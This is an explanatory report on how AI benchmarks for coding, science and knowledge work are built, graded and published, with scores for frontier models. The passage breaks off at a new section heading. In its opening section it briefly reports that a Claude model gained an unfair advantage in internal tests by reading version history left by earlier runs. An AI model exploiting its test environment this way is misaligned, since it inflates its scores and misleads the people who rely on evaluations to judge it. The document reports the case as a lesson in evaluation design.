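# What benchmark scores show about frontier AI models in software engineering, scientific research and knowledge work

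## How a model's score is produced

An AI benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a fixed way of grading the answers. Researchers run a model on the tasks, grade its answers and report a score, usually the percentage of tasks solved. Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google publish these scores whenever they release a frontier model, which is one of the most capable general AI models available at the time. The scores cover programming, scientific research and professional work such as law and finance, and they are much of the public evidence on how fast AI is improving.

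Benchmarks for earlier language models consisted mostly of questions that the model answered in a single response. Many current benchmarks test agents, which are models that work in steps, using tools such as a web browser or a terminal (a window for typed commands), until they submit a result. Scoring an agent requires a more complex setup than scoring single answers, and every part of that setup can change the score.

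### One task, from instruction to score

Terminal-Bench is a widely used test of command-line work. One of its tasks is to build a Linux kernel, the core of an operating system, from source code. *On Data Engineering for Scaling LLM Terminal Capabilities* (2026) lists four components in every Terminal-Bench task: a written instruction, a sandboxed computer, a suite of tests, and a reference solution that demonstrates one valid approach. The sandbox is a container, a sealed-off software environment that behaves like a separate machine. The agent can't damage anything outside it, and each run can start from the same clean state. Without a clean start, earlier runs can affect the score. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* reports that Claude, the company's model, gained an unfair advantage in some internal tests by reading the version history left by earlier runs.

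A language model only produces text, so it needs a harness to operate this computer. The harness is the software around a model that gives it instructions, tools and memory during a test. Terminal-Bench comes with a simple harness, Terminus 2, that works with any model. *Toward Generalist Autonomous Research via Hypothesis-Tree Refinement* (2026) describes a run that paired it with OpenAI's GPT-5.5. The model receives the instruction and replies with keystrokes. The harness types them into the terminal and sends back what appears on the screen, which the model uses to choose its next keystrokes. When building a kernel, for example, the model might find that a library is missing, fail to compile the code, and try again with different settings. The loop ends when the agent submits its work or reaches a limit on time or steps.

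A grader then determines whether the result counts. Here the grader is the test suite, a program that inspects the computer as the agent left it. The agent's own account of its success does not affect the score. Anthropic's engineers give the example of a flight-booking agent that ends by saying the flight is booked. The agent has succeeded only if a reservation exists in the database.

An attempt, also called a trial, is one run at one task, and the score is the average over tasks and attempts. In the GPT-5.5 run, the researchers put 36 of the benchmark's 89 tasks into a development set. The agent solved 21 of the 36, for a reported score of 58.33%. The two decimal places overstate the precision, since one more success would have added almost three points. The score also depends on both the model and the harness, and the same model may do better or worse in a different harness.

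### Four kinds of grader

Automatic tests suit programming because software either runs or does not. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of real problem reports from popular Python projects, a solution passes only if it makes the failing tests succeed without breaking tests that already worked. Checking a solution this way takes little effort, and anyone can reproduce the result. But tests cover only what their writer thought to check, so clumsy code that no maintainer would accept can pass, and sound work can fail on a technicality. According to Anthropic, an audit of Terminal-Bench found the second problem. If an instruction asks for a script without saying where to put it, and the tests check only one folder, an agent can lose the point even though it followed the instruction.

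An answer key is simpler still. The 2025 American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a contest for school pupils that is also used as a benchmark for models, has 30 problems whose answers are whole numbers from 000 to 999, so a blind guess almost never succeeds. Because this sort of key covers only the final answer, a model that reaches the right number by faulty reasoning gets full credit. A rigid key can also cause a correct answer to be marked wrong because of its form. Anthropic's engineers found one grader that rejected "96.12" because the expected answer was "96.124991…".

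Much scientific and professional work has no tests or answer key, but human experts can judge it. When Anthropic launched Claude Mythos 5, the company's scientists compared the model's molecular biology hypotheses with those of its Opus models, without knowing which model had produced each one, and preferred the Mythos hypotheses about 80% of the time. Experts can judge whether a hypothesis is original and useful, but finding out whether it is true takes laboratory work. At the time of the launch, an independent lab's study had corroborated one of the hypotheses. Experts are also slow and expensive, and they disagree with each other.

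For that reason, many benchmarks use another model as the grader, usually with a rubric that lists the points a good answer should contain. A model can mark thousands of long reports overnight. But its verdicts vary between runs, and Anthropic's engineers advise checking them closely against human experts' judgments before relying on them. A model may also miss errors that it would make itself. *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's launch page for the model of that name, reports that the company used its own GPT-5.4 to grade answers from its own models and Anthropic's on HealthBench Professional, a medical benchmark. OpenAI describes this as the benchmark's intended procedure, and the scores include an adjustment for answer length, but the grader still came from the same company as some of the models it graded.

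Graders also differ in whether they give partial credit. A strict grader gives an agent that completes nine of ten steps the same score as one that fails at the first. OpenAI's figures for OSWorld 2.0, a test of operating a computer through its screen, include partial credit, so a score of 72.6% does not mean the model finished 72.6% of the tasks.

### Attempts, effort and the human yardstick

Models do not behave identically from run to run, and a task that one attempt solves may defeat the next. The plain score, pass@1, is the share of tasks a model solves in a single attempt. Two other measures use several attempts. Pass@k counts a task as solved if at least one of k attempts succeeds, and pass^k counts it only if all of them do. If a model has probability p of solving a task and the attempts are independent, then

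pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k  and  pass^k = p^k.

If a model has a 75% chance of solving a task on each attempt, the chance that at least one of three attempts succeeds (pass@k) is about 98%, and the chance that all three succeed (pass^k) is about 42%. Pass@k fits work in which someone can easily recognise the good attempt, and pass^k fits work that has to succeed every time. Artificial Analysis, a firm that measures models independently of their developers, uses the stricter measure in its 80-task test, *AA-AnalystAgent*, where the headline score is the share of tasks that a model solves on all five attempts.

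Real results depart from the formula. On SRE-Bench, where a model has to work out the logic of a compiled program without its source code, OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra solved 88.0% of tasks in one attempt and 99.2% within four. Its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, solved 55.9% in one attempt and 68.7% within four. If Sol had had a 55.9% chance of solving every task on each attempt, it would have solved about 96% within four. The shortfall means that Sol's failures were concentrated in tasks it could hardly ever solve, where extra attempts help little.

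Developers also let users choose how much reasoning a model does before and between its actions, with effort settings such as "high", "xhigh" and "max". The programmer Willison (2026), who asks each new model to draw a pelican riding a bicycle, reports in *GPT‑6.2 Astra and GPT‑6.2 Sol* that GPT-6.2 Astra's drawing cost 11.55 cents at high effort, 17.70 at xhigh and 88.71 at max. Published scores usually come from the more expensive settings. OpenAI reports GPT-6 Astra's highest score at any effort, and Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* reports scores at the highest available effort unless otherwise noted. A customer who runs a model on a cheaper setting may not get the same performance.

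Judging whether a model works better than a person requires a human baseline as well as the model's percentage score. The baseline is the result qualified people achieve, or the time they take, on the same tasks. METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a research group in Berkeley, built its best-known benchmark on such timings. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, by the journalist Lee (2026), describes how the group hired programmers and recorded how long they took. One job, speeding up a tool for testing trading strategies, took about eight hours. METR pays at least $50 an hour, so one baseline for a 160-hour task would cost $8,000 or more, and METR would have to find an experienced programmer who could take a month away from other work.

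Some human baselines measure something other than time. ARC-AGI-3, the ARC Prize Foundation's test of learning in unfamiliar environments, looks at how efficiently people use their actions. The foundation's Greg Kamradt reported that GPT-6 Astra surpassed the human figure on 96% of levels. Most scores in launch tables have no human baseline. OpenAI lists GPT-6 Astra's 57.9% on Terminal-Bench 4.0 beside the scores of rival models but gives no human score, so readers can't tell whether a good engineer would score 40% or 90%.

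### The life of a benchmark

Benchmarks become less useful as models approach the maximum score. The standard example is MMLU, a multiple-choice test of subjects from genetics to international law, whose history Lee traces. Guessing yields 25%. GPT-2 scored 32.4%, and GPT-3, the best model when the test appeared in 2020, scored 43.9%. By 2023, GPT-4 had reached 86.4%. Scores then rose more slowly, to 88.7% for GPT-4o in 2024 and 90.2% for GPT-4.1 in 2025. Companies have since stopped reporting MMLU scores.

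The last stage is saturation, when leading models score so close to the ceiling that the benchmark no longer separates them. The ceiling is often below 100%. About 6.5% of MMLU questions contain errors, and where the answer key is wrong, a model that answers correctly loses the point. A model therefore can't score much above 93% by answering correctly. Frontier models from 2024 on all scored between 88% and 93%, so the differences among them could be noise. Faulty tasks can also distort low scores. Anthropic's engineers say that when a frontier model fails a task on every one of many attempts, the task is usually broken.

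Models can score close to 100% when a benchmark's tasks are clean. Artificial Analysis' *AIME 2025 Benchmark* reports scores of 99.0%, 98.7% and 97.0% for the three best models on the mathematics examination. Scores can also rise quickly. Language models went from 40% to over 80% on SWE-bench Verified in one year. Near the maximum score, only the hardest tasks remain unsolved, so a large improvement in a model may raise its score by only a point or two. A plateau there is therefore poor evidence that progress has stopped.

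Researchers respond with harder tests. Dan Hendrycks, the lead author of MMLU, helped to produce Humanity's Last Exam in early 2025, when the best model scored 13.4%. Lee gave the leading score as 44.7% in April 2026, and by November Anthropic was reporting 74.2% for Claude Fable 5.2. That model used tools, which can help on a test of knowledge. Others release a new version of a test under the same name. GPT-6 Astra scored 53.3% on the main set of FrontierCode 1.1, a programming benchmark, and 42.8% on FrontierCode 2.0. The drop comes from the change in the test, so scores on different versions are not comparable.

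### Who publishes the scores

Most readers first see a score on the developer's launch page. The developer chooses the tests, the settings and the rival models, and several rows in OpenAI's table for GPT-6 Astra come from internal benchmarks that outsiders cannot check. OpenAI also warns that it ran its models in a research environment or through its API, where output may differ slightly from what ChatGPT users get. Launch tables can still include results that are unfavorable to the developer. OpenAI calls GPT-6 Astra "the world's most intelligent and aligned model", but on the same page it lists the model's score of 61.2 on Artificial Analysis' Intelligence Index, a composite of several tests, next to 65.7 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1.

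Developers give longer accounts in the system card, the document reporting their tests of a model at release. Anthropic refers readers to the system card for its evaluation methods. Much of a system card concerns a model's dangers rather than its usefulness. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), for example, has chapters on biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement.

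Benchmark developers often keep an official leaderboard and sometimes run models themselves. The OSWorld team ran the Claude models listed in OpenAI's table, using the test's official settings. Anthropic had used modified tasks and grading in its system card for Fable 5.1.

Outside organisations also test models. Artificial Analysis's *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* lists the number of questions and repeats, the scoring method and the use of tools for each test. Epoch AI, a research organisation, runs some benchmarks itself with the same documented settings for every model and collects other results from leaderboards and primary sources. METR focuses on the length of task that models can complete. Vals AI produces an index of scientific work that OpenAI cited when it launched GPT-6.2 Astra, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, Claiming Frontier Performance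 at Lower Cost* (2026).

At that launch, OpenAI advertised cleaner code among the improvements. On the same day, *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026), by the outside tester Artificial Analysis, confirmed a five-point rise on Artificial Analysis' general index but found no gain over GPT-6 Astra on its index of coding agents. It also named the harness and effort setting used. OpenAI's claim and the coding result can both be true, since a model may write tidier code without solving more tasks, but a buyer would want to know both. Outside testers also have ties to the industry. A week earlier, Artificial Analysis had launched a knowledge-work benchmark in partnership with Google DeepMind.

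### The models and their dates

The scores in later sections come mainly from these models, listed by the date on which each first became available:

- Late 2025: Claude Opus 4.5 (Anthropic) and GPT-5.2 (OpenAI). Lee places GPT-5.2 two months before Claude Opus 4.6, which came out in February 2026.
- 9 June 2026: Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 (Anthropic), the date of the report in Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026). The two are one underlying model. Fable has safeguards that hand some requests, chiefly on cybersecurity and biology, to a weaker model, an arrangement known as fallback; Mythos, for approved users, has some of those safeguards lifted.
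- 3 September 2026: GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI), at first for a limited set of organisations, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). Its launch table already includes Claude Opus 5 and Claude Fable 5.1.
- 13 October 2026: Gemini 4 Argon (Google), which Kavukcuoglu (2026), in *Gemini 4 Argon*, opened to developers and consumers.
- 9 November 2026: Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, again one underlying model, the subject of Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026).
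- 10 November 2026: Gemini 4 Carbon, Google's stronger successor to Argon, with the release notice from Kavukcuoglu (2026), in *Gemini 4 Carbon is now available*.
- 17 November 2026: GPT-6.2 Astra and the cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol, the publication date of OpenAI's system card for both.

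## Benchmarks of software engineering

The best-known coding benchmarks descend from SWE-bench, which researchers built from the public records of real software projects. An open-source project keeps its code in a public repository, where users report faults as "issues". To fix a fault, a programmer submits a patch, which is a set of lines to add and remove, in a pull request. The project's maintainers then merge the patch or ask for changes. Each merged fix provides most of what a benchmark task needs: a description of a real fault, the code that contained it, a working solution and often some new tests.

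### How SWE-bench works

Sphinx, a Python program that generates documentation, is one of the 12 projects in the benchmark. Suppose a user reported that links in Sphinx break whenever a page title contains an ampersand, and a maintainer fixed the fault and added a test for it. To make a task from this, the benchmark's builders restore the repository to its state just before the fix and hide the fix and the new test. The model receives the old code and the text of the issue, which Epoch AI describes as what a maintainer would have seen. Working as an agent, the model looks for the cause, edits the files and submits a patch.

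The grader applies the patch to the old code and runs two sets of tests. The fail-to-pass tests failed because of the fault and should succeed once it is fixed. In this example, one might build a page titled "Salt & Pepper" and check that the link works. The pass-to-pass tests succeeded before the patch and should still succeed after it. They catch a patch that repairs ampersands but breaks ordinary links. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* explains that a patch must pass both sets to resolve the issue. The grader does not judge the code's style or compare the patch with the maintainer's fix, so a quite different solution can earn the point.

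The maintainers wrote those tests to check their own fixes, and OpenAI found some so specific, or so unrelated to the issue, that a correct solution could fail them. It also found issue descriptions too vague to show what a solution had to do. SWE-bench Verified removes the worst cases. It is a subset of 500 problems that human engineers checked and judged solvable, most of them simple bug fixes in well-known Python projects.

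SWE-bench Pro uses the same procedure with harder problems. Its 1,865 problems come from 41 actively maintained repositories, including business applications. A fix often involves changing several files and might take a professional hours or days. The builders tried to keep the answers out of models' training data by publishing the problems from only 11 of the repositories, holding back those from another 12, and taking the rest from 18 private codebases belonging to start-ups.

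### The climb on Verified and Pro

Claude models have repeatedly set records on Verified. CodingFleet's *Claude Fable 5 complete review* traces their scores from 33.4% through 49.0% and 62.3% to 80.9%, which Claude Opus 4.5 reached in November 2025. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 gives 88.6% for Claude Opus 4.8, 93.9% for Claude Mythos Preview and, in June 2026, 95.5% for Claude Mythos 5. Opus 4.5 left about 95 of the 500 problems unsolved and Mythos 5 left about 22, so the number of failures fell by about three quarters in seven months.

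OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 55.6% on Pro in December 2025, and Anthropic's Mythos 5 scored 80.3% six months later. Most of that 25-point difference reflects Anthropic's models overtaking OpenAI's. By June, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had reached only 58.6%, three points above GPT-5.2, while Anthropic's Opus 4.8 had reached 69.2%.

When scores are this high, faults in the benchmark matter about as much as faults in the models. OpenAI has stopped using Verified, citing leaked answers and faulty tests, and its *Separating signal from noise* estimates that about 30% of Pro's tasks are broken too. If that is right, a model can earn at most about 70 points from sound tasks, and Mythos 5 must have passed a fair number of broken ones. Some faults make tasks easier to pass. For example, an incomplete fix can pass when the tests check too little of the requested feature.

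Mythos 5 solved 92.2% of the 300 problems in SWE-bench Multilingual, which cover nine programming languages, so its high score on SWE-bench Verified doesn't depend on Python. It scored 54.9% on SWE-bench Multimodal, which adds screenshots and design mock-ups to the issue descriptions. Faults that a user can only show in a picture, such as a misaligned menu, seem to remain much harder to fix.

### Beyond the single patch

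In every SWE-bench task, the model is given some code and a reported fault and must write a patch. Several newer benchmarks cover other work that programmers do, such as setting up servers, connecting systems to each other and working out why a running service has slowed down.

Terminal-Bench gives models tasks such as building a Linux kernel, and its grader inspects the whole machine instead of a patch. Leading models had solved most of version 2.1's 89 tasks by June 2026. Anthropic reported 88.0% for Mythos 5, 84.3% for Fable 5 and 82.7% for Opus 4.8. Fable 5 would probably have scored higher if its safeguards had not handed some runs to Opus 4.8. The Terminal-Bench team then released version 3.0, with 74 harder tasks in seven domains, because models had saturated many of the old ones. The best score on the new version was 34.4%, by GPT-5.6 Sol. Fable 5 scored 33.8% and Opus 4.8 scored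 21.1%, a gap of almost 13 points, compared with less than two on version 2.1.

The team now releases the benchmark in numbered versions and regularly changes its tasks. By September, developers were reporting scores on version 4.0, on which Fable 5 led GPT-5.6 Sol by seven points; the two had previously been level.

DeepSWE takes a different approach to leaked answers. Its tasks are set in real repositories, but its builders invented them, so there is no past fix for a model to have seen in training. The tests check what the program does and leave the details of the implementation open. Vellum, a software company, counts 113 tasks in version 1.1. OpenAI's launch table for GPT-6 Astra gives these scores for the two benchmarks:

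| Model | Terminal-Bench 4.0 | DeepSWE v1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 57.9% | 74.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 55.8% | 67.4% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 52.6% | 73.7% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 44.5% | 69.9% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 37.3% | 72.7% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 19.1% | 73.8% |

Gemini 3.8 Flash, a cheaper Google model, comes second on DeepSWE and last by a wide margin on Terminal-Bench. Terminal-Bench separates the models clearly, but on DeepSWE all six fall within seven points of each other, and one task is worth almost a point. Artificial Analysis (2026) ran the tests independently and got a similar order on Terminal-Bench 4.0, with 59% for GPT-6 Astra, 52% for Fable 5.1 and 40% for GPT-5.6 Sol. On DeepSWE it found the reverse of OpenAI's order, with Sol at 72% and Astra at 68%. DeepSWE has therefore nearly stopped separating the leading models, although about a quarter of its tasks remain unsolved.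 Those tasks may be much harder than the others, or some of them may be faulty.

APEX-SWE comes from Mercor, a company that supplies expert data and tests to AI developers. Its integration tasks require an agent to build systems and connect them, and its observability tasks require it to diagnose problems from code and logs. Mercor's *Claude Fable 5 tops APEX-SWE with a 20-point lead* (2026) reports that Fable 5 scored 65.5%, up from 45.3% for Opus 4.8, the largest jump between consecutive frontier releases that the company had recorded. Each score has a margin of error of a little over six points, and the two ranges do not overlap.

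Most of that gain came from diagnosis. Fable 5 solved 69.7% of the observability tasks, 26 points more than Opus 4.8, and no earlier model had reached 50%. Differences in tool use, recorded in Mercor's logs, may explain the gap. Opus 4.8 read code one file at a time, while Fable 5 made about ten parallel tool calls per run to search code, run tests and query logs. Fable 5 pulled out only the lines it needed and read a whole file less than once per run on average, compared with about ten times for Opus 4.8. It also used 36% less reasoning text, so longer reasoning does not explain its higher score.

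### Whether maintainers would accept the patches

All of these benchmarks mainly test what the software does. A maintainer reviewing a pull request also checks whether the code is readable, follows the project's conventions and leaves unrelated parts alone. METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) measured how much this difference matters.

METR recruited four active maintainers of projects in SWE-bench Verified, two from the machine-learning library scikit-learn and one each from Sphinx and the testing tool pytest. They reviewed 296 AI-written patches, which covered 95 of the benchmark's 500 issues. The patches came from GPT-5 and four Claude models, from the first Claude 3.5 Sonnet to Claude Sonnet 4.5. The maintainers worked on GitHub, as they normally do, and did not know whether a person or a model had written each patch. For each patch, they decided whether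 to accept it and gave their main reason if they did not.

For the main result, METR assumed that maintainers would reject every patch that failed the automatic tests. To check this, it had the maintainers review some of the failed patches, covering 27 issues. They found a valid patch for only one issue.

Maintainers also disagree with each other and change their minds, so METR needed a human baseline. It gave the reviewers 47 of the original human patches, all of which the projects had merged, and the reviewers accepted only 68%. METR therefore divides each model's acceptance rate by 68%, so a model with 34% of its patches accepted gets an adjusted score of 50%.

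Even after this adjustment, the maintainers' acceptance rate was on average 24 percentage points below the automatic test score (standard error 2.7 points). Maintainers would not have merged roughly half of the patches that passed the tests. Without the adjustment, the gap was about 35 points.

Some of the rejected patches only had bad style or ignored the project's standards. Others broke code elsewhere in the project or did not solve the reported problem. These failures cast more doubt on the benchmark, because its tests are supposed to catch them. The reasons for rejection also differed between models. The improvement from Claude Opus 4 to Claude Sonnet 4.5 was mostly in code quality, where GPT-5 was substantially weaker than the Claude models.

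METR does not conclude that the models could not write acceptable code. Each had one attempt, whereas a human developer usually gets comments and revises the patch, and better instructions might have removed many of the style problems. The maintainers may have recognised some of the human patches, which would raise the baseline and exaggerate the gap, but METR also told them to overlook missing tests, which favoured the models.

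The study also gives only weak evidence that the gap between test scores and maintainer acceptance is widening. Acceptance rose 9.6 points a year more slowly than test scores, with a standard error of 5.5. When METR kept only the models that had been the best at their release, the difference shrank to 4.1 points, with a standard error of 12.1, which is compatible with no difference. The newest model in the study is several releases older than Mythos 5, so the one-half figure can't be applied to Mythos 5's 95.5%.

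### Grading the quality of the code

METR's experiments helped motivate FrontierCode, a benchmark from Cognition, the company that makes the coding agent Devin. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) reports that more than 20 open-source developers wrote 150 tasks for repositories they maintain, spending over 40 hours on each task. The developers also listed their criteria for accepting a patch. Some criteria are blockers, which a patch must meet before the developers would merge it. The others cover qualities such as readability and carry different weights. A patch that fails any blocker scores zero, and any other patch scores the weighted share of criteria it meets.

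Checking such criteria automatically required new methods. Agents have to write tests as well as code, and the grader runs an agent's tests on the old, faulty version of the program. Tests that pass there don't detect the fault. Another check limits which files a patch may change and how much it may add. Lu and colleagues also use a language model to adapt the reference tests to each patch, so that a correct solution doesn't fail because it names a function differently. A model judges more subjective qualities, such as whether the code follows the project's usual patterns.

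One task shows how a working patch can fail. In a C++ project, the agent has to write a helper called LOG_WARNING, which prints warnings to the error stream, and then use it for every warning in the code. When a warning ran over several lines, Claude Opus 4.8 consistently used the helper for the first line and sent the other lines straight to the error stream. The output is the same either way, so a test of the output would pass. But if a maintainer later changed LOG_WARNING to write to a file, the first line of each warning would go to the file and the rest would still go to the screen. The project's maintainer had made this a blocker, so the patch scored zero, which is a severe penalty for something a reviewer could fix with one comment.

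The results come in three nested sets: Extended, with all 150 tasks, Main, with the hardest 100, and Diamond, with the hardest 50. Fable 5 came out the day after the benchmark did. Anthropic's figures put its FrontierCode scores beside those on SWE-bench Pro:

| Model | SWE-bench Pro | FrontierCode Main | FrontierCode Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 80.0% | 46.3% | 29.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 69.2% | 34.3% | 13.4% |
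| GPT-5.5 | 58.6% | 25.5% | 5.7% |

Fable 5 solved four fifths of the tasks in Pro but scored less than a third on Diamond. Diamond's stricter standard and its choice of tasks each explain part of the difference. Opus 4.8 scored 51.8% on the full set of 150 tasks, 17 points below its score on Pro. It scored another 38 points lower on Diamond, which applies the same standard to only the harder tasks in the set. Diamond also leaves more room than Pro to measure progress. Fable 5 more than doubled Opus 4.8's score on Diamond, while its score on Pro was about 11 points higher.

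Lu and colleagues keep FrontierCode's tasks private to avoid contamination. They report that its false positive rate, meaning how often it accepts wrong solutions, is 81% lower than SWE-bench Pro's. Outsiders can't easily check that figure because they can't see the tasks.

Cognition has since revised the benchmark twice. Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1* lists only the Main and Extended sets for the first revision. On Main, OpenAI reported 53.5% for Fable 5, 53.4% for Opus 5 and 53.3% for GPT-6 Astra, which is effectively a tie. Fable 5 had scored 46.3% on the original Main set, so its score rose seven points with no change to its training.

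On version 2.0, the leading models' scores are spread out again. In November 2026, Anthropic reported 49.1% for Claude Fable 5.2, 45.5% for Claude Opus 5.5, 42.8% for GPT-6 Astra, 41.1% for Gemini 4 Carbon and 32.4% for Fable 5.1. Fable 5.2's gain of almost 17 points over Fable 5.1 suggests that progress on code quality has also been fast.

Grading the same patches twice shows more clearly how much a stricter standard lowers scores. Snorkel AI's *Senior SWE-Bench* does this for 100 tasks from 12 open-source projects. Its basic solve rate is the share of runs that produce correct software. Its "tasteful" solve rate also requires each patch to pass four quality checks, including one for bloat and one that compares it with an expert's solution. Claude Opus 5 has a basic rate of 62.1%, Fable 5.1 has 57.9%, and Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol each have 53.7%. All four have a tasteful rate of 34.7%, so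 about 35% to 44% of their correct solutions fail on quality. This roughly agrees with METR's finding, though the models here are much newer and the tasks harder.

Two language models, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4, score the comparison with the expert's solution, and Snorkel AI averages their scores. The company set a low pass mark, anything above 2 out of 5, and calibrated it against human reviewers. The four-way tie at 34.7% shows that a benchmark of about 100 tasks can do little to rank the leading models.

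Senior SWE-Bench also gives agents less help. Snorkel AI reports that the median instruction in Senior SWE-Bench is 31% as long as in SWE-bench Pro. One sample task from SWE-bench Pro is almost 6,000 characters long. It describes a fault in a library catalogue, names the functions to write and gives rules for handling stray brackets. A sample task from Senior SWE-Bench is about 550 characters long and reads like a message from a colleague. It describes a database backlog that keeps growing on the live servers without causing a crash and clears after a restart, and the agent has to find the cause.

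Short task instructions make grading harder, because two good programmers might build the same feature in incompatible ways. For feature tasks, Snorkel AI has another agent follow an expert's instructions to write tests suited to each submission. Before accepting a task, the company runs this agent three times on the reference solution, which must pass every time, and three times on the unchanged code, which must never pass.

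### Bounded fixes and the rest of the job

Benchmarks now give good evidence about one part of software engineering, which is making a defined change to existing code when tests can confirm the result. They contain thousands of tasks that come from real projects and are easy to grade. Frontier models have become very good at this work, even allowing for faulty tasks in the benchmarks.

Models can now handle much larger tasks than small code changes. In ProgramBench, an agent gets a compiled program and its documentation and has to rebuild the source code from scratch. The programs include SQLite, a widely used database, and the compiler for the PHP language. Anthropic left out 34 of the 200 tasks because the original programs failed too many of the tests. On the rest, Mythos 5's versions passed 84% to 93% of the hidden tests, depending on how many working sessions it had. These figures are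 the share of tests passed, not the share of programs rebuilt perfectly. The agent also had guidance, because it could run the original program at any time to see the correct behaviour.

Most programmers have no such reference, and they often begin with a request that leaves out something important. *Ambig-SWE* (2025) removed details from the issues in SWE-bench Verified and found that models had trouble telling complete instructions from incomplete ones. When the models did ask the user, they got the information they needed and improved by up to 74% over working without interaction. Those models are now old, and OpenAI describes GPT-6 Astra as better at asking focused questions when the answer could change the outcome. But none of the coding benchmarks in its launch table measures this. A FrontierCode agent, for instance, works from start to finish without human intervention, so a model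 gets no credit for asking useful questions.

Design is also hard to score. FrontierCode and Senior SWE-Bench check whether a patch fits an architecture that the maintainers have already chosen, which is a narrower skill than choosing a good one. FrontierSWE comes closer to open-ended engineering. Its first version had 17 very large problems, such as speeding up a production compiler, and allowed 20 hours for each. It graded solutions on quantities such as speed and the share of features that worked. Two solutions could score the same on those measures even if one were far harder for the next programmer to understand. On version 2, Anthropic reported 69.9% for Fable 5.2, 65.5% for GPT-6 Astra and 62.3% for Opus 5.5.

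A poor design usually causes trouble later, during maintenance, when someone has to change the code for a purpose its author did not foresee. These benchmarks grade work when the agent submits it. FrontierCode's blockers reflect what experienced maintainers expect to cause trouble, as with the split warnings in the C++ project, but the benchmark does not test those expectations by making later changes. Measuring maintenance directly would mean giving agents months of successive requests on the same codebase and recording whether each change took longer or broke more than the last.

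## Benchmarks of scientific research

Benchmark builders can usually check a software repair, but they can't grade answers to a scientific question that no one has answered yet. They therefore test parts of research, with the oldest benchmarks covering the smallest parts. They test the knowledge a scientist starts from, calculations with known results, or the analysis of existing data.

### Exam questions

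GPQA Diamond is a set of 198 graduate-level multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. Its builders wanted questions that non-experts could not answer by searching the web. Inside Job's *GPQA Diamond* (2026) explains that they kept only questions that subject experts answered correctly and most non-experts got wrong. Responses are scored against an answer key. Experts with PhDs score 69.7%.

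OpenAI reports a score of 96.0% for GPT-6 Astra, and the five other models in the same table score between 92.6% and 95.3%. The best and worst models are about seven questions apart, so the test no longer separates frontier models. The scores still show that these models know graduate-level science and can reason with it. But every question is multiple choice and has an answer that an expert already knew.

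Humanity's Last Exam is larger and harder, with 2,500 questions from across the academic disciplines. Most need a short written answer, which a model checks against the official answer. The organisers tried each proposed question on leading models of the time and dropped any that the models answered correctly. This filter keeps hard questions, but it also keeps questions whose official answer is wrong, because a model that answers them correctly appears to fail. FutureHouse, a non-profit that builds AI for science, audited the text-only chemistry and biology questions in 2025 and found that published research contradicted about 29% of the answers. The organisers' own review put the figure at about 18%.

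Errors in the answer key must limit scores at some point, but a pause in progress can be mistaken for that limit. AI Stats, a site that collects published results, lists a score of 64.7% with tools for Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. Claude Fable 5.1 scored only slightly higher in September, at 65.0%, but Fable 5.2 scored 74.2% in November.

*Claude Fable 5.1 & Claude Mythos 5.1 Benchmarks Explained* (Zeeb, 2026) reports that Fable 5.1 scored 60.9% on a test of knowledge without tools, only four points lower than with them. GPT-6 Astra scored 57.2% with tools, well behind three Claude models that it beat on GPQA Diamond. On HLE-Diamond, a related test, Artificial Analysis ranks the newer GPT-6.2 Astra second, behind Fable 5.2. The two models rank in the same order on the hard questions of CritPt v2, a test of reasoning in physics.

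### Research mathematics

Epoch AI's FrontierMath consists of several hundred original problems, almost all of them unpublished, written by expert mathematicians. The 43 hardest make up Tier 4, which is research-level mathematics. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, a typical FrontierMath problem takes a specialist several hours, and the hardest take days.

The model can reason at length and run short Python programs. It then submits a Python function that returns its answer, often a whole number or an algebraic expression. It earns one point if the answer is correct and none otherwise. It has a limit of a million tokens, the word fragments in which models read and write, and has to submit once it has used 660,000.

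OpenAI reports that Astra scored 97.6% on FrontierMath Tier 4. Epoch AI has published two of the 43 problems and scores models on the other 41, so Astra's score corresponds to 40 correct answers. Claude Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 each scored 87.8%, or 36 out of 41. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* recorded that in 2025 GPT-5 Pro had solved six of the 48 private problems then in use.

The problems changed between those results. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* reported in May 2026 that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of all FrontierMath problems, and that most of the flags looked valid. Version 2, released on 12 June, corrected 135 problems and dropped 12, together 42% of the collection. Of the original 50 problems in Tier 4, Epoch AI corrected 12 and removed seven. Scores went up and the ranking of models stayed broadly the same, according to Backlist's *FrontierMath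 v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*. A score of 97.6% would hardly have been possible on version 1, however good the model. Specialists had written and vetted the problems, but so few people could solve them that errors probably went unnoticed.

OpenAI funded FrontierMath and has exclusive access to part of it. In version 1, it had 28 of the 48 private Tier 4 problems, with their solutions, and Epoch AI held back the other 20. A company that can see the problems could train a model on them or choose the version of a model that does best on them. But unless OpenAI has received more problems since, Astra also did well on those OpenAI could not see. Even if all seven of the removed problems came from the held-back set, 13 would remain, and Astra must have solved at least 12 of them. Anthropic reached 87.8% without OpenAI's access. OpenAI's access may therefore have contributed to Astra's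 ten-point lead, but it gives little reason to doubt that models can do this mathematics.

A model can reach a correct final answer without a proof. For example, it can guess a general formula from a few small cases, but a mathematician would have to show why the formula holds.

### Whole investigations

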